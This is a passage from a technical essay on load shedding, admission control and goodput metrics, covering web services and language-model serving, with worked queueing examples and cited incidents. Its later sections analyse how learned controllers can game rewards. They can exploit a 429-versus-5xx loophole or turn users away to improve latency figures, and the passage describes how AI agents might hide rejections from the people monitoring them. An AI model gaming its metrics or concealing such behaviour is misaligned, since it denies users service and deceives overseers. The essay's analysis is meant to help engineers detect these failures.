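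The server fails to recover because a request with 90 others ahead of it waits about 9 seconds. By the time the server answers, the client has given up and sent the request again, which keeps the queue long. Without retries, the queue would slowly drain, since the server can finish half a request per second more than it receives. When Alvaro and colleagues cut the arrivals to 8 per second after the spike, the simulated system recovered quickly. Turning away about 16% of normal traffic for a while restored service for the rest. These rejections were needed even though the normal load of 9.5 requests per second was below the server's capacity of 10.

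Some traffic spikes don't require rejecting requests. In the model in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026), a system recovers by itself from a small enough shock, and its goodput rises briefly because of the extra traffic. After a larger shock, the backlog grows without bound and goodput collapses.

Such a collapse prolonged a large outage at Amazon in October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* describes a system that manages physical servers and must hold a current "lease" on each one before customers can start new virtual machines there. After a database fault, the system had to renew so many leases at once that attempts timed out before they finished and went back into the queue. Nearly two hours after the database recovered, engineers throttled incoming work and restarted some of the machines running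 the system, which emptied their queues. About 75 minutes later, the system had renewed all the leases. Meanwhile, customers received "request limit exceeded" errors. Because the engineers throttled work and restarted machines together, the summary doesn't show how much the throttling contributed to the recovery.

Throttling also helped at the launch of Pokémon GO. Google reports that synchronised retries from players' phones produced spikes of 20 times the previous global peak. Its engineers limited how much of the game's traffic the load balancers accepted, which let Niantic restore normal operation and start adding capacity.

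In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared rejection with other remedies in a controlled experiment that ran language models on one graphics processor with the serving program vLLM. They sent requests at 60% of its capacity, raised the rate to 270% for 107 seconds, and then returned to 60% for 12 minutes. Clients gave up after 120 seconds and retried up to three times. With four attempts per request, the 60% load could grow to 240% of capacity. When the researchers used no control, clients received no answers to requests from the last 12 minutes. Service recovered when the researchers either rejected retries beyond 10% of first attempts or set a small limit on vLLM's queue.

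These rejections did little for requests sent during the overload. With the limit on retries, about as many of those requests got an answer as with no control. A third remedy, a proxy in front of vLLM that attached each retry to the work already under way for the same request, did better. Every request from the overload onwards got an answer, though some were late. So rejection can be far better than doing nothing and still not be the best option. However, the load was synthetic, and the third remedy failed when vLLM immediately cancelled the work of clients that had given up, which left the retries nothing to attach to.

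Rejection can also fail outright, as in a YouTube outage Google describes, where a risky load-shedding procedure caused a cascading failure instead of fixing the problem. According to Google's *Handling Overload*, rejecting a simple in-memory lookup takes almost as much work as answering it, so a server can be overloaded while spending most of its processor time on rejections.

### Three questions about a rejection

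These cases suggest three questions for judging whether a rejection helps users:

1. Would the rejected request have received a useful answer, meaning a correct one that arrived in time?
2. Did the rejection increase the number of requests that received useful answers?
3. Does the record that produces the figure include the rejection?

Rejecting a request that would have received a useful answer can improve only the metric, unless the rejection helps other requests. If the answer would have come too late anyway, rejecting the request does little harm to the user, who at least learns of the failure sooner. When a rejection denies one user a useful answer but lets several others get theirs, someone has to weigh the loss against the gain.

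In the queue with room for 100 requests, only about one accepted request in 3,800 gets an answer within 500 ms, so almost none of the requests that the server rejects after the change to K = 10 would have received a useful answer. Reducing K further to 1 makes the server reject another 42 requests per second, nearly all of which would have been answered in time.

A rejection that helps users can still make the reported latency misleading. With K = 10, accepted requests have a p99 of 167 ms. That figure is accurate, but a report that gives only this number leaves out the 23 people per second whom the service turned away.

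If goodput, the number of useful answers, rises after a change to the admission rule, the cause may be a change in traffic at the same time. A load test avoids this problem by applying the same load with and without the rule. Yanacek describes how Amazon pushes test traffic far past the point where services break. If load shedding works, goodput levels off near full capacity and stays there as load rises. If availability falls quickly to zero, the service needs more shedding. The tests record latency and availability at both the client and the server.

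### Rejecting with spare capacity

The clearest abuse is rejecting requests that the service has room for. Team B's tuner rejected 102 such requests, which freed no capacity that anyone else needed.

At Amazon, a false positive is a request rejected by a service that still has capacity, and teams try to keep the false positive rate at zero. According to Yanacek, a rate that is regularly above zero means either that the protection is too sensitive or that some servers are overloaded while others have room. The second case points to a problem with scaling or load balancing, and a team may respond by improving the software or moving to larger machines. In both cases the team treats false positives as a fault to fix, even if they make the accepted requests faster.

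The number of rejections that count as wrongful depends on the period over which the team measures capacity. The server with K = 1 is busy whenever it rejects a request, so an instantaneous check would find no wrongful rejections. Over any longer period, the server rejects half its traffic and is idle nearly half the time. A program scored on the instantaneous rate could therefore keep a queue that is far too short and still show no wrongful rejections.

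### Dropping requests that are already too late

Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes a web search that has been queued for 10 seconds. The user has probably refreshed the page by then, so Google sees no point in answering the first request. A service that drops such requests easily satisfies the first two questions, provided it records them as failures.

Dropping only expired requests is not enough. Suppose the overloaded server has unlimited room but discards any request that has waited 500 ms before its turn comes. In the same queue model, it answers about 83 requests per second in time, finishes another 17 too late and discards 20. Many of the requests it keeps have little time left when work on them begins. Similarly, when Zhang and Wang cancelled abandoned work in vLLM, the retries that ran typically started less than half a second before their 120-second deadline.

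A server can do better by estimating how long the work will take and dropping requests that can't finish in time. Amazon has clients send their deadline with each request so that servers can do this. But the estimate may be wrong. Yanacek notes that a server can't tell in advance whether an answer is in its cache and therefore quick to fetch. If the estimator assumes it isn't, the server will drop requests that would have finished in time. A tuner that controls the estimate could label any slow request as unable to meet its deadline. A team can check for this by letting a small random sample of those requests run anyway.

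### Always dropping the longest requests

If the shop's order-history exports take 3 seconds because of the work they need, one export uses as much server time as 30 product pages. During an overload, rejecting one export may let 30 shoppers see their pages.

A rule that always rejects exports is harder to defend. On a quiet day the server has time for them, so each rejection is wrongful. In a long overload the rule does help other shoppers, but the same customers are rejected every time they ask for an export. Operators of language-model services face the same conflict when they decide whether to reject long prompts.

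Goodput counts only answers that arrive within 500 ms, so a 3-second export never counts, even if the customer is happy to wait. A program scored on goodput can reject every export without lowering its score. The team needs to set a separate limit for exports, perhaps 10 seconds, and count useful answers for each kind of request.

### Shedding crawlers before people

Yanacek gives the example of a search engine's crawler, a program that reads an online shop's pages to index them. Its requests matter, but it can return when traffic is lighter, whereas a shopper may leave. Rejecting the crawler's requests first seems right even if they would have received useful answers and the total number of useful answers doesn't rise, because answering shoppers is worth more than answering the crawler. So the number of useful answers isn't always the right measure.

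Google gives each request one of four levels of importance, and an overloaded server rejects the least important first. The top level is for requests whose failure would seriously affect users, and the bottom level is for traffic that can often go unanswered. Google expects teams to have enough capacity for all the traffic they anticipate in the top two levels. Regular rejections at those levels would mean that a team has too few servers, even if the service chose sensibly which requests to reject.

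The choice of labels matters as much as the rule. A tuner that could relabel requests could move slow ones to the lowest priority level and reject them with apparent justification. Even when the labels are accurate, a simple count of answered requests can be misleading. If a shopper has to call one operation to start a checkout and another to finish it, a server that accepts every start and rejects the finishes may answer many requests while nobody manages to buy anything. Yanacek therefore advises giving priority to the finishing operation.

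Health checks, the small requests a load balancer sends to test whether a server works, need the highest priority. If an overloaded server rejects them, the load balancer sends that server's traffic to the remaining servers. Those servers can then become overloaded, reject their own health checks and stop receiving traffic too, as cspinetta describes in *Autoscaling Won't Save You from Overload*.

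### How shedding can hide the need for more servers

Many services have an autoscaler, a program that adds servers when the existing ones get too busy, often based on processor use. Load shedding lowers processor use, and Yanacek warns that if it starts at a level similar to the one that triggers the autoscaler, the autoscaler may add servers late or never.

Suppose one server can handle 100 requests per second at full processor use and receives 120. It starts shedding requests at 70% processor use, while the autoscaler adds a server only above 75%. The server then accepts 70 requests per second and rejects 50, or 42% of the traffic. Its processor use stays at 70%, so the autoscaler doesn't add a server. With a second server, each would handle 60 requests per second at 60% processor use, and neither would reject any.

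Whether the service could have usefully answered the requests it rejects depends on how long the shedding lasts. Load shedding is most valuable in the first few minutes, when some rejection is unavoidable because new servers take time to start. If it continues for a week, the service is rejecting users it could have served by adding a machine. A tuner scored on latency and server cost would score better by continuing to reject them.

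Shedding can also hide a lack of reserve capacity. Amazon spreads services over several separate groups of datacentres, called Availability Zones, and plans for the loss of one. Suppose a service runs in three zones at 60% processor use. If one zone fails, the servers in the other two would need to run at 90% to handle all the traffic. An engineer who looked only at processor use would think the service was safe, but if the servers begin shedding at 70%, they will reject about 22% of the traffic.

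Google recommends setting the thresholds so that the autoscaler acts before load shedding begins. Amazon also relies on its alarms for rejected traffic. Yanacek writes that when one goes off, the team's priority is to add capacity and deal with the current bottleneck. The alarm alerts people to an overload that the autoscaler may have missed because of shedding, but only if the service counts the requests it rejects.

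## What a learning controller does when it may reject requests

An engineer who sets how many requests an overloaded server may hold can weigh the users it turns away against faster responses for the rest. A controller that learns this limit by trial and error is guided only by its reward, and its decisions also determine which requests count toward that reward.

Monitoring that misses visitors who leave a slow page misreports the site's latency, but it doesn't change how the site behaves. If it misses about the same share of slow requests under two settings, it may still show which setting is better. When a controller may reject requests, the error can change with its decisions. If its score is the mean latency of accepted requests, it can improve the score by making requests faster or by changing which ones it accepts. Trial and error doesn't distinguish between the two, so the controller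 settles on whichever combination gives the lowest mean.

### How the reward sets the length of the queue

The overloaded server described earlier, which receives 120 requests per second and can answer 100, has room for K requests at a time. A controller could choose K by trying every value from 1 to 100 and keeping the one with the best long-run reward.

If the reward depends only on the latency of accepted requests, the controller chooses K = 1, the setting that rejects more than half the traffic. With a slightly different reward, where the controller loses points for every second an accepted request takes and scores zero for a rejection, its best policy is to reject every request.

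A controller rewarded for the number of completed requests chooses K = 100, because a longer queue leaves the server idle less often. Going from K = 30 to K = 100 adds only one completed request every 14 seconds and makes nearly every answer miss the 500 ms limit.

A reward that combines the two concerns charges the controller for each rejection and for the time that requests spend in the server. If a rejection costs c and each request costs 1 for every second it spends there, then

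cost per second = c × rejections per second + average number of requests in the server

With c = 1, K = 1 gives a total penalty of 66 per second, with 65.5 for rejections and 0.5 for time. K = 100 gives 115, with 20 for rejections and 95 for time. The total is lowest at K = 9, where it is about 29.8, with 23.9 for rejections and 5.9 for time.

| What the controller is scored on | K it chooses | Rejected | Mean response time of accepted requests | Goodput per second |
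|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latency of accepted requests | 1 | 54.5% | 10 ms | 54.5 |
| Cost, with c = 0.1 | 3 | 32.2% | 21 ms | 81.4 |
| Cost, with c = 1 | 9 | 19.9% | 62 ms | 96.1 |
| Cost, with c = 10 | 19 | 17.1% | 146 ms | 99.5 |
| Goodput, with a 500 ms limit | 30 | 16.7% | 251 ms | 99.9 |
| Cost, with c = 100 | 31 | 16.7% | 261 ms | 99.9 |
| Completed requests | 100 | 16.7% | 950 ms | 0.03 |

The penalty for a rejection has to come from a judgment about users, because it can't be derived from anything the server measures. K = 9 is the best choice only for penalties between about 0.80 and 1.06, and below 0.03 the controller goes back to K = 1. Setting the penalty too low is worse here than setting it too high. At a tenth of the right penalty, the server rejects another 15 people per second, whereas at ten times the right penalty, accepted users wait 84 ms longer on average and the server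 rejects slightly fewer people.

Some of the users whom the controller rejects at K = 9 would rather have waited. If the server had room, a request that found 50 others ahead of it would expect an answer in 0.51 seconds. At c = 1, that wait is about half as bad as a rejection. But accepting the request would also delay every request that arrived after it, and those delays count against the controller too. If users chose whether to join and considered only their own waits, they would keep joining until the server held 100 requests. So a rejected user's preference for waiting doesn't show that the controller chose badly.

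### Rejections that confirm themselves

A learning controller can measure how long a request takes only if it accepts the request. It therefore gets evidence of its mistake when it wrongly accepts a request, but not when it wrongly rejects one.

During a database fault, the shop's controller might learn that order-history exports are slow and start rejecting them all. If engineers repair the database the next day, the controller keeps rejecting exports because it has no new ones to learn from. Its data still support the decision, since every export it accepted during the fault was slow.

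Bad luck can have the same effect as a fault. A controller might accept ten requests of each kind, then permanently reject any kind that included a slow one. If the service handles 100 kinds of request and 2% of the requests of each kind are slow, about 18 kinds will have a slow request among their first ten. The controller will reject those 18 kinds even though they are no slower than the other 82.

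The simplest remedy is to keep accepting, as a test, a small random share of the requests that the controller would otherwise reject. A controller that seeks to maximize its reward may avoid doing this. In *Admission Control of Quasi-Reversible Queueing Systems*, Comte and Moyal (2025) study rules that admit or reject customers in a broad family of queueing models. For models with a finite number of states, they prove that one of the best rules of the type they consider always makes the same decision in the same state. Once a controller has found such a rule, each test acceptance lowers its reward as long as conditions stay the same, but the controller can detect a change in conditions only through test acceptances.

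Raeis, Tizghadam and Leon-Garcia (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Admission Control in Delay-sensitive Service Systems*, use a simulation to find out how long a rejected job would have taken. When their controller rejects a job, a simulated copy of the system starts in the same state and runs the job. The simulation can run faster than real time, so the controller learns at once whether the rejection was a mistake. The controller's only input is the queue lengths, but the method also requires building a simulation that behaves like the real system. This was easy in the paper's experiments because the "real" system was also a simulation. For a live service, an outdated simulation could confirm wrong rejections, just as an outdated record does.

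Rejections can outlast their cause even without learning. An engineer's article on DZone, a site for software developers, describes a limiter that adjusted how many requests a service could work on at once. After heavy bursts, it sometimes kept rejecting many requests although traffic had returned to normal. The software that should have reported finished requests was overwhelmed, so the limiter counted those requests as still running and rejected new ones.

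### Traffic drawn to servers that fail quickly

A controller that routes requests learns most about the servers it sends traffic to, so its routing decisions shape the data it learns from. In the invented dress shop example, the load balancer sent more traffic to a region full of errors because errors used little processor time. Google's *Load Balancing in the Datacenter* describes a similar failure caused by a misleading count of active requests.

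Under this policy, each client sends its next request to one of the servers with the fewest of that client's requests in progress. This normally works well because busy servers take longer to answer and so accumulate active requests. But a broken server may return errors much faster than a healthy one returns answers, so it appears to be free and clients send it more requests. Google says its engineers learned about this problem "the hard way" and calls it "sinkholing".

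Suppose a load balancer keeps the number of active requests equal on ten servers. Nine answer in 100 ms, and the tenth returns an error in 1 ms. The broken server finishes 100 requests in the time a healthy one finishes one, so it receives 100 of every 109 requests, or 92%. If the latency record includes errors, the median falls from 100 ms to 1 ms while most requests fail.

Google's fixed rule reached this state without any learning. A learned router scored on the latency of all responses would be directly rewarded for reaching it, because sending requests to the broken server would earn the highest score. Google's remedy is to count each recent error as an active request, so that a failing server looks busy. Google prefers a more elaborate policy, in which servers report their error rates and processor use to clients, and failed requests lower a server's share of later traffic.

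### What published controllers are rewarded for

Raeis and colleagues' controller accepts or rejects each job that arrives at a network of queues. Their objective is to reject as few jobs as possible that would have finished in time, on the condition that no more than 10% of accepted jobs exceed a delay limit. They derive the reward from this objective. In their first experiment it has these values:

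| Decision | Job finishes in time, or would have | Job is late, or would have been |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | +0.8 | −7.2 |
| Reject | −1 | 0 |

The −1 penalty for wrongly rejecting a job makes the controller accept riskier jobs. If the effect on later jobs is ignored, accepting a job is the better choice when it has more than an 80% chance of finishing in time. Without the penalty, the threshold would be 90%.

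Raeis and colleagues report that, after training, the controller accepted about 82% of jobs, and about 10% of those were late. The delay guarantee's 90% figure covers only accepted jobs, so the share of all jobs that were accepted and finished in time is lower, at about 74%. Jobs arrived at about 95% of the rate the network could handle, so it could eventually have served them all. Whether the controller was right to reject 18% depends on how much a late answer is worth. In a second experiment, where late jobs counted as useless, the controller greatly increased throughput compared with accepting everything.

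Comte and Moyal also use reinforcement learning to admit or reject customers, in a model where customers may give up and leave. Like the first experiments of Raeis and colleagues, their study uses a queueing model and involves no real users.

*TopFull* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested learned controllers on software closer to a real service: open-source benchmark applications made of many small services. According to the KAIST project's page, the controllers set the rate at which the application admits requests for each API, meaning each operation that clients can call, and adjust it to the severity of the overload. TopFull achieved 1.82 times the goodput of DAGOR, the load-shedding system developed for WeChat, and 2.26 times that of another controller, Breakwater. A refused request adds nothing to goodput, so TopFull could not have gained this advantage merely by rejecting requests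 that would have been slow.

The 2026 autoscalers change how many copies of a service, called replicas, are running, but they cannot reject requests. Their rewards and reports still show how much depends on what counts as a failure. *Learning to Remember* (Shaikh, Reali and Femminella, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a controller that can change two settings: the processor use at which Kubernetes, a common system for running services, adds replicas, and whether the test traffic is multiplied by one, two or three. The paper points out that choosing the lowest multiplier does not amplify demand, and that the controller cannot admit less than the original traffic.

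The reward is a weighted sum of four parts:

- 0.55 for latency, with full marks at a mean of 20 ms or less, half marks at 50 ms and a penalty above that
- 0.25 for processor use close to the target that the controller has set itself
- 0.12 for successful requests, with full marks at 99% or more and the logarithm of the success rate below that
- 0.08 for stability, as a penalty for adding or removing replicas

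This reward counts refusals and timeouts as failures, since it treats any error response or request longer than 20 seconds as one. It would still be a poor reward for a controller that could reject requests. Cutting mean latency from 50 ms to 20 ms would raise the reward by 0.275, while rejecting half of all requests to do so would lower it by only about 0.20. Dropping just below 99% success accounts for 0.12 of that loss, and falling from there to 50% adds only another 0.08. Shaikh and colleagues had no reason to guard against this, since their controller couldn't reject anything, but another team might copy the reward into a system that can.

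The reported figure also depends on how the paper summarises latency. Shaikh and colleagues' controller kept mean latency within 50 ms in 98.8% of one-minute intervals. It kept 90th-percentile latency, a stricter test, within the same limit in 95.9%. The mean latency of KEDA, the rule-based autoscaler used for comparison, never exceeded the limit, but its 90th-percentile latency did in about 5% of intervals, once for 24 minutes in a row. The paper reports both measures and explains the difference.

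*BACC* (Liu, Farkiani and colleagues, 2026) has the most complete count. It treats a request as a violation if it returns an error or takes longer than 500 ms, and divides the violations by all requests offered. Refused and slow requests therefore both count against the autoscaler and stay in the denominator. The paper measures latency at a relay program next to the server, so it leaves out any wait before a request reaches the relay.

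BACC is designed to run as few replicas as possible while keeping violations (requests that fail or are slow) within an error budget, such as 5% over the whole period. It allows more violations within that budget when this lets it run fewer replicas. When Liu and colleagues replayed a day of regular traffic, BACC used 16.7% fewer replicas than Kubernetes' built-in autoscaler, but violations rose from 1.9% to 3.8%, which is roughly 230,000 more of the day's 12.4 million or so requests. On bursty traffic, BACC used about 50% more replicas and reduced violations from 9.7% to 4.3%. It worked as designed in both cases, and a team that wants fewer violations than 5% has to set a lower limit.

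*SLO-Scaler* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses predictions instead of reinforcement learning. Its program forecasts how likely each service is to exceed its latency target (SLO) and adds replicas where it finds a bottleneck. With bursty traffic, the rate of SLO violations was 6.7%, compared with 15.3% for the built-in Kubernetes autoscaler. The SLO is set on 95th-percentile latency, and the paper doesn't state how it counts failed or timed-out requests. The counting method would affect control as well as the reported results, because the same percentile is one of the program's inputs. If timed-out requests were missing from it, a badly overloaded service could appear to meet its target and get no extra replicas.

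### Bad objectives, loopholes and concealment

When a controller rejects too many requests, there are three quite different explanations, and each calls for a different response.

The first is a bad objective that the controller optimises correctly. If the reward depends only on latency, for example, the controller maximises it by choosing K = 1. Anyone can predict this before the controller runs by reading the reward and working through a simple model. The remedy is to change the reward.

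A loophole is harder to foresee, because the objective looks sound and the fault lies in how the service measures it. Suppose a tuner's reward favors low p99 latency and heavily penalizes 5xx errors. The service has two limits on traffic, one that rejects requests with a 503 and one that rejects them with a 429. A search that adjusts both limits will find that tightening the second lowers latency without adding to the error count, since a 429 is not a 5xx error. The search can find this without any information about what the codes mean, and the designer could read the reward many times without noticing the gap. An independent count of offered and answered requests would expose it.

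To conceal what it does, a system must choose its actions partly according to what the people monitoring it will notice. For example, it might reject requests only in hours when nobody compares the two counts. The published controllers have no information from which to predict what people will notice. Raeis and colleagues' controller receives the queue lengths, and Shaikh and colleagues' receives 13 numbers for each of the last eight minutes, all about load, latency, settings and time. AI agents that can read logs, code and instructions may have the information they would need.

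A controller can appear to be hiding its rejections when it is only avoiding a penalty. If an alarm sounds when rejections exceed 5% and the controller loses points for each alarm, it may settle at 4.9% without any model of its overseers. One test is to change what the overseers can see while keeping the reward and the traffic the same. A controller that is only avoiding the penalty would not change its behaviour, but one that was hiding its rejections might if it knew about the new monitoring.

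None of this work documents a deployed controller that learned harmful shedding, whether through a bad objective, a loophole or concealment. The closest real incidents involved Google's load-balancing rule and the limiter in the DZone article, neither of which used learning. But the lack of cases is weak evidence that the problem is rare, because the experiments described here ran on simulations, benchmark applications and test clusters, and several of the controllers could not reject requests. To recognise harmful shedding in a live service, an operator would have to know what would have happened to the rejected requests if they had been accepted. Raeis and colleagues estimated this by simulation, but an ordinary log of a rejected request does not include it.

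## Dropped requests and delayed tokens in language-model serving

An admission controller decides whether to accept each request when it arrives. A language-model server sends its answer a few tokens at a time over several seconds, so it can also drop a request partway through or control when it sends the tokens. Both affect the metrics engineers use to judge the server.

### Token-level figures

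Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The server first processes the whole prompt and produces the first token, a stage known as prefill. It then produces the remaining tokens one at a time, and usually sends each to the user as soon as it is ready. Engineers measure three times:

- Time to first token (TTFT) runs from the request's arrival until the first token, including any time in a queue.
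- Time between tokens (TBT) is the gap between one token and the next.
- Time per output token (TPOT) is the average gap over the whole answer.

A request typically has one limit on time to first token (TTFT) and another on time between tokens (TBT) or time per output token (TPOT). It meets its service-level objective (SLO) only if it stays within both limits. SLO attainment is the share of requests that meet their objective, and goodput is the number that do so per second.

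### Why goodput rewards abandoning a late request

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting SLO and Goodput Metrics in LLM Serving*, describe two "ridiculous phenomena" that follow from these definitions. A server can raise its goodput by dropping requests that have already missed a limit, and it can improve its TBT by delivering tokens later than it could. They write goodput as

goodput = sum over all requests of (mᵣ × nᵣ) / T

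where mᵣ is 1 if every token of request r met its deadline and 0 otherwise, nᵣ is the number of tokens in the answer, and T is the length of the period. (Leaving out nᵣ gives the more common version, which counts requests.) A single late token reduces a request's contribution to zero, and nothing the server does afterwards can restore it. Any further work on that request takes time from others that can still count, so a scheduler that maximises goodput stops working on it.

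Suppose a server handles one request at a time and must finish each one within 5 seconds of its arrival. Request A arrives at 0 seconds and needs 6 seconds of work. B arrives at 2 seconds and C at 4 seconds, and each needs 2 seconds. At 5 seconds, A has missed its limit with one second of work left.

| What the server does at 5 seconds | A | B | C | Goodput over 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
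| Finishes A, then serves B and C | 1 s late | 1 s late | 1 s late | 0 |
| Abandons A | No answer | On time | On time | 0.2 per second |
| Pauses A until B and C are done | 5 s late | On time | On time | 0.2 per second |

Abandoning A raises goodput from zero to one on-time answer every 5 seconds. Pausing A raises it by the same amount and still gives A's user an answer, though goodput doesn't count that answer because it is late. The server can finish A without lowering goodput only because it has a second to spare at the end. In a lasting overload, some other request that can still meet its limit is always waiting, so A would stay paused indefinitely.

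Whether abandoning A is right depends on how useful a late answer is. Someone who asked for a summary of a long document would hardly notice one extra second, and might reasonably prefer the first row of the table, where everyone gets an answer slightly late. Wang and colleagues argue that delay harms users less than losing the answer does, but goodput gives no more credit for an answer that is one second late than for one that never comes.

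### Holding tokens back

A limit on TBT sets each token's deadline by the token before it:

deadline of token i = delivery time of token i − 1 + TBT limit

Delivering one token early therefore makes the next token due earlier. A server can avoid this by storing finished tokens and releasing them at an even pace.

Suppose the TBT limit is 200 ms and an answer has 20 tokens. The server produces the first token after 100 ms and the next nine at 50 ms intervals. It then stalls for a second while it processes another user's prompt, and produces the last ten tokens at 50 ms intervals.

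| Delivery | First token | Longest gap | Average gap (TPOT) | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As soon as each token is ready | 100 ms | 1,000 ms | 100 ms | 2.00 s |
| One token every 150 ms | 100 ms | 150 ms | 150 ms | 2.95 s |

Delaying delivery meets the TBT limit that immediate delivery breaks, even though every token after the first reaches the user later. Wang and colleagues tried this with the serving program vLLM. Storing tokens and releasing them more slowly reduced the longest gaps between tokens without lowering throughput, but it did not shorten users' waits.

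A limit on TPOT would not reward the delay, since the average gap gets worse. But an average can hide a stall that leaves the user with nothing to read, for example one that comes after only two tokens. Wang and colleagues instead tie each deadline to reading speed:

dᵢ = V × i

Here dᵢ is the deadline of token i. The paper calls V a speed, but the formula works only if V is the time a reader needs for each token. A reader who needs 100 ms per token finishes the first ten tokens in the example at 1.1 seconds and waits 450 ms for the eleventh. With delayed delivery, the same reader is 950 ms behind by the end. A reader who needs 200 ms per token never waits in either case, despite the one-second stall.

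The paper applies the same criticism to chunked prefill, a widely used technique that splits the processing of a long prompt into pieces so that answers already being generated don't stall. In the paper's tests, chunked prefill removed many stalls, but users would not have noticed a lot of them because they still had text to read. This argument applies only when a person reads the answer as it arrives. A program that needs the complete answer before it can act gains nothing from early tokens, and the framework can handle that case by giving every token the same deadline.

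### Smooth goodput

To give late answers some value, Wang and colleagues propose "smooth goodput". It starts from how far the user falls behind, which is the largest lateness of any token:

lᵣ = largest value of (tᵢ − dᵢ)

where tᵢ is the time at which token i arrives. They use the largest value instead of the average because a server that catches up later can't give back time the user has already spent waiting. The benefit of a request and the total are then

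benefit(r) = nᵣ − α × f(lᵣ)

smooth goodput = sum of all benefits / T

The function f converts lateness into a loss, and the weight α sets how much that loss matters for a particular application. The paper leaves the choice of f open.

In the example with requests A, B and C, suppose that each answer has 100 tokens, that α is 5 and that f is the number of seconds by which the answer misses its 5-second limit. Smooth goodput is then lowest, at 20 tokens per second, if A is abandoned and counts for nothing. It is 27.5 if A is paused and 28.5 if all three requests finish slightly late.

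That ranking is easily reversed, though. The formula credits tokens as the server generates them, even if it never finishes the answer. If A had received 80 of its 100 tokens when the server dropped it, dropping it would score 28, more than pausing it. And if f grows without limit, very late answers have a negative value. With the numbers above, a 100-token answer that is more than 20 seconds late lowers the score, so the server would score higher by dropping it before generating any tokens. A team that adopts the measure needs to add a separate penalty for unfinished answers.

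The paper's re-evaluation ran a small language model on one graphics processor and increased the rate of chat requests to 9 per second, far beyond capacity. Throughput rose and then levelled off. Smooth goodput also rose at first, but fell once users had to wait a long time for the first token, so it showed an overload that throughput didn't. But ordinary goodput would also fall in an overload, and the experiments didn't include a scheduler that drops requests, which is where smooth and ordinary goodput should differ most.

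### The case for rejecting early

Abandoning a request midway wastes the work already done on it. If a server can predict on arrival that a request will finish late, it can reject the request immediately, which saves computation and lets the user try elsewhere. *LegoDiffusion* (2026), a system for generating images, adds up the remaining work of the requests in progress, estimates when a new request would finish, and rejects it if that would be too late.

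Zhang and Wang, whose overload tests showed that a limit on retries could restore service, also measured how much work is wasted when clients abandon requests late. When vLLM cancelled requests whose clients had given up, 79–85% of the prompt tokens it processed belonged to requests that it later cancelled. Between a quarter and a half of that wasted work was already on the graphics processor, where cancellation could not stop it. vLLM's own counter of prompt tokens adds a prompt only once the answer has started, so it missed between a third and a half of the tokens processed, and an engineer who relied on it would have greatly underestimated the server's work.

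Servers may also have reason to drop requests that have already waited too long. *Ascendra* (Ikram, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that when a server handles a backlog of late requests in order of arrival, the requests behind them become late too. Adding machines would solve this, but it is slow because the hardware is specialised, so the paper proposes dropping some requests during temporary overloads.

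This is the same argument as for load shedding in general, and it depends mainly on whether the refused request would really have been late. For language models, TTFT is easier to predict than the length of an answer. *Scorpio* (Tang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) estimates TTFT by adding up the prefill times of the requests ahead in the queue, and its timing models explain over 90% of the variation in the measured times. Its predictor's ranking of answers by length had a Kendall correlation of 0.54 with the true ranking, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no association. A refusal based on the prompt queue is therefore better supported than one based on predicted answer length.

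### What these systems count

Scorpio rejects requests that it expects to miss their limits. Tang and colleagues define its SLO attainment as

attainment = requests that met both limits / all requests that arrived

and state explicitly that a rejection counts as a miss. Rejecting a request can then improve the figure only if it helps another request meet its limits. At 15 requests per second, Scorpio's goodput was up to 14.4 times that of the systems it was compared with. On a 20-minute record of real traffic, it met the limits of 1.25 times as many requests as the early-rejection rule of Mooncake, a production platform, and about twice as many as standard vLLM.

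The same paper uses a less careful measure for starvation, which is when a request waits far too long. The measure is the largest ratio of any request's waiting time to its TTFT limit. A rejected request stops waiting, so rejection keeps this ratio low however many users the server turns away. Scorpio and Mooncake, which reject early, scored 10 to 100 times better than the systems that don't.

Even when goodput excludes rejected requests, it can be a poor measure of what users experience. *PrismServe* (2025) excludes from goodput any request that it rejects or that times out, fails or exceeds its latency limit. Its goodput peaked at 18.80 requests per second when 24 arrived per second, and was only 12.6% lower, at 16.44, when 64 arrived. It served 78% of arriving requests within the limit in the first case and 26% in the second. No scheduler could have served all 64, but goodput alone makes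 the two situations look similar. The limit also covers only TPOT, so a long wait for the first token does not reduce goodput unless the request times out.

Ikram and colleagues use "goodput" to mean a percentage of requests, and aim to keep it at 90% or more. They write that dropping requests lets a system maintain its goodput when load exceeds capacity. That can be true if goodput is a rate, such as timely answers per second. But if requests arrive at 1.5 times the rate a server can handle, it can answer at most two-thirds of them on time, so the percentage can stay at 90% only if dropped requests are excluded from the total.

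Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Scheduling the Unschedulable*, warn that the slowest response times among completed requests "can improve for the wrong reason" when a scheduler drops, defers or cancels work. They simulated a program that decides when to send requests to a hosted language model. One policy gave each class of request a fixed quota. Another divided capacity according to the expected length of the answers, and deferred or rejected the longest ones under stress. With many long requests and medium congestion, the results were:

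| Policy | p95 of completed requests | Completed | Met their deadline | Time until the run ended | Goodput per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed quotas | 20.9 s | 70% | 60% | 26.4 s | 1.4 |
| Division by expected length | 45.2 s | 92% | 88% | 58.8 s | 0.9 |

The quota policy looks better on latency because it completed fewer of the long requests. It also has higher goodput, even though far fewer of its requests met their deadlines. The figures are consistent with runs of about 60 requests, with goodput calculated as timely answers divided by the length of the run. If so, the quota policy produced about 36 timely answers in 26 seconds and the other policy about 53 in 59 seconds. Leaving long requests undone raised the quota policy's goodput by ending its run sooner. Over the same 59 seconds, its goodput would have been about 0.6 timely answers per second.

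Some of the completion rates are also hard to interpret. In one test with high congestion, the harshest rejection rule averaged 29 rejections per run, yet the completion rate was 100%. Either the rejected requests were completed later or the rate excludes them, and the paper's definition of the metric doesn't make clear which. Yuan and colleagues do recommend reading latency, completion and goodput together, which is enough to reveal the problem with the quota policy.

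Benchmark rules can close these gaps. *When Does Decomposition Help?* (2026), a comparison of designs for language-model servers, counts the successful requests that were due to start within a fixed period, including those that finish after it, and divides by the period's length. Because the period is fixed, dropping long requests can't shorten it. A separate test fails any configuration whose error rate is above 1% or whose 95th-percentile TTFT keeps growing from one 30-second interval to the next. Team B's tuner refused 1.02% of requests, which would have narrowly exceeded the error limit if refusals counted as errors.

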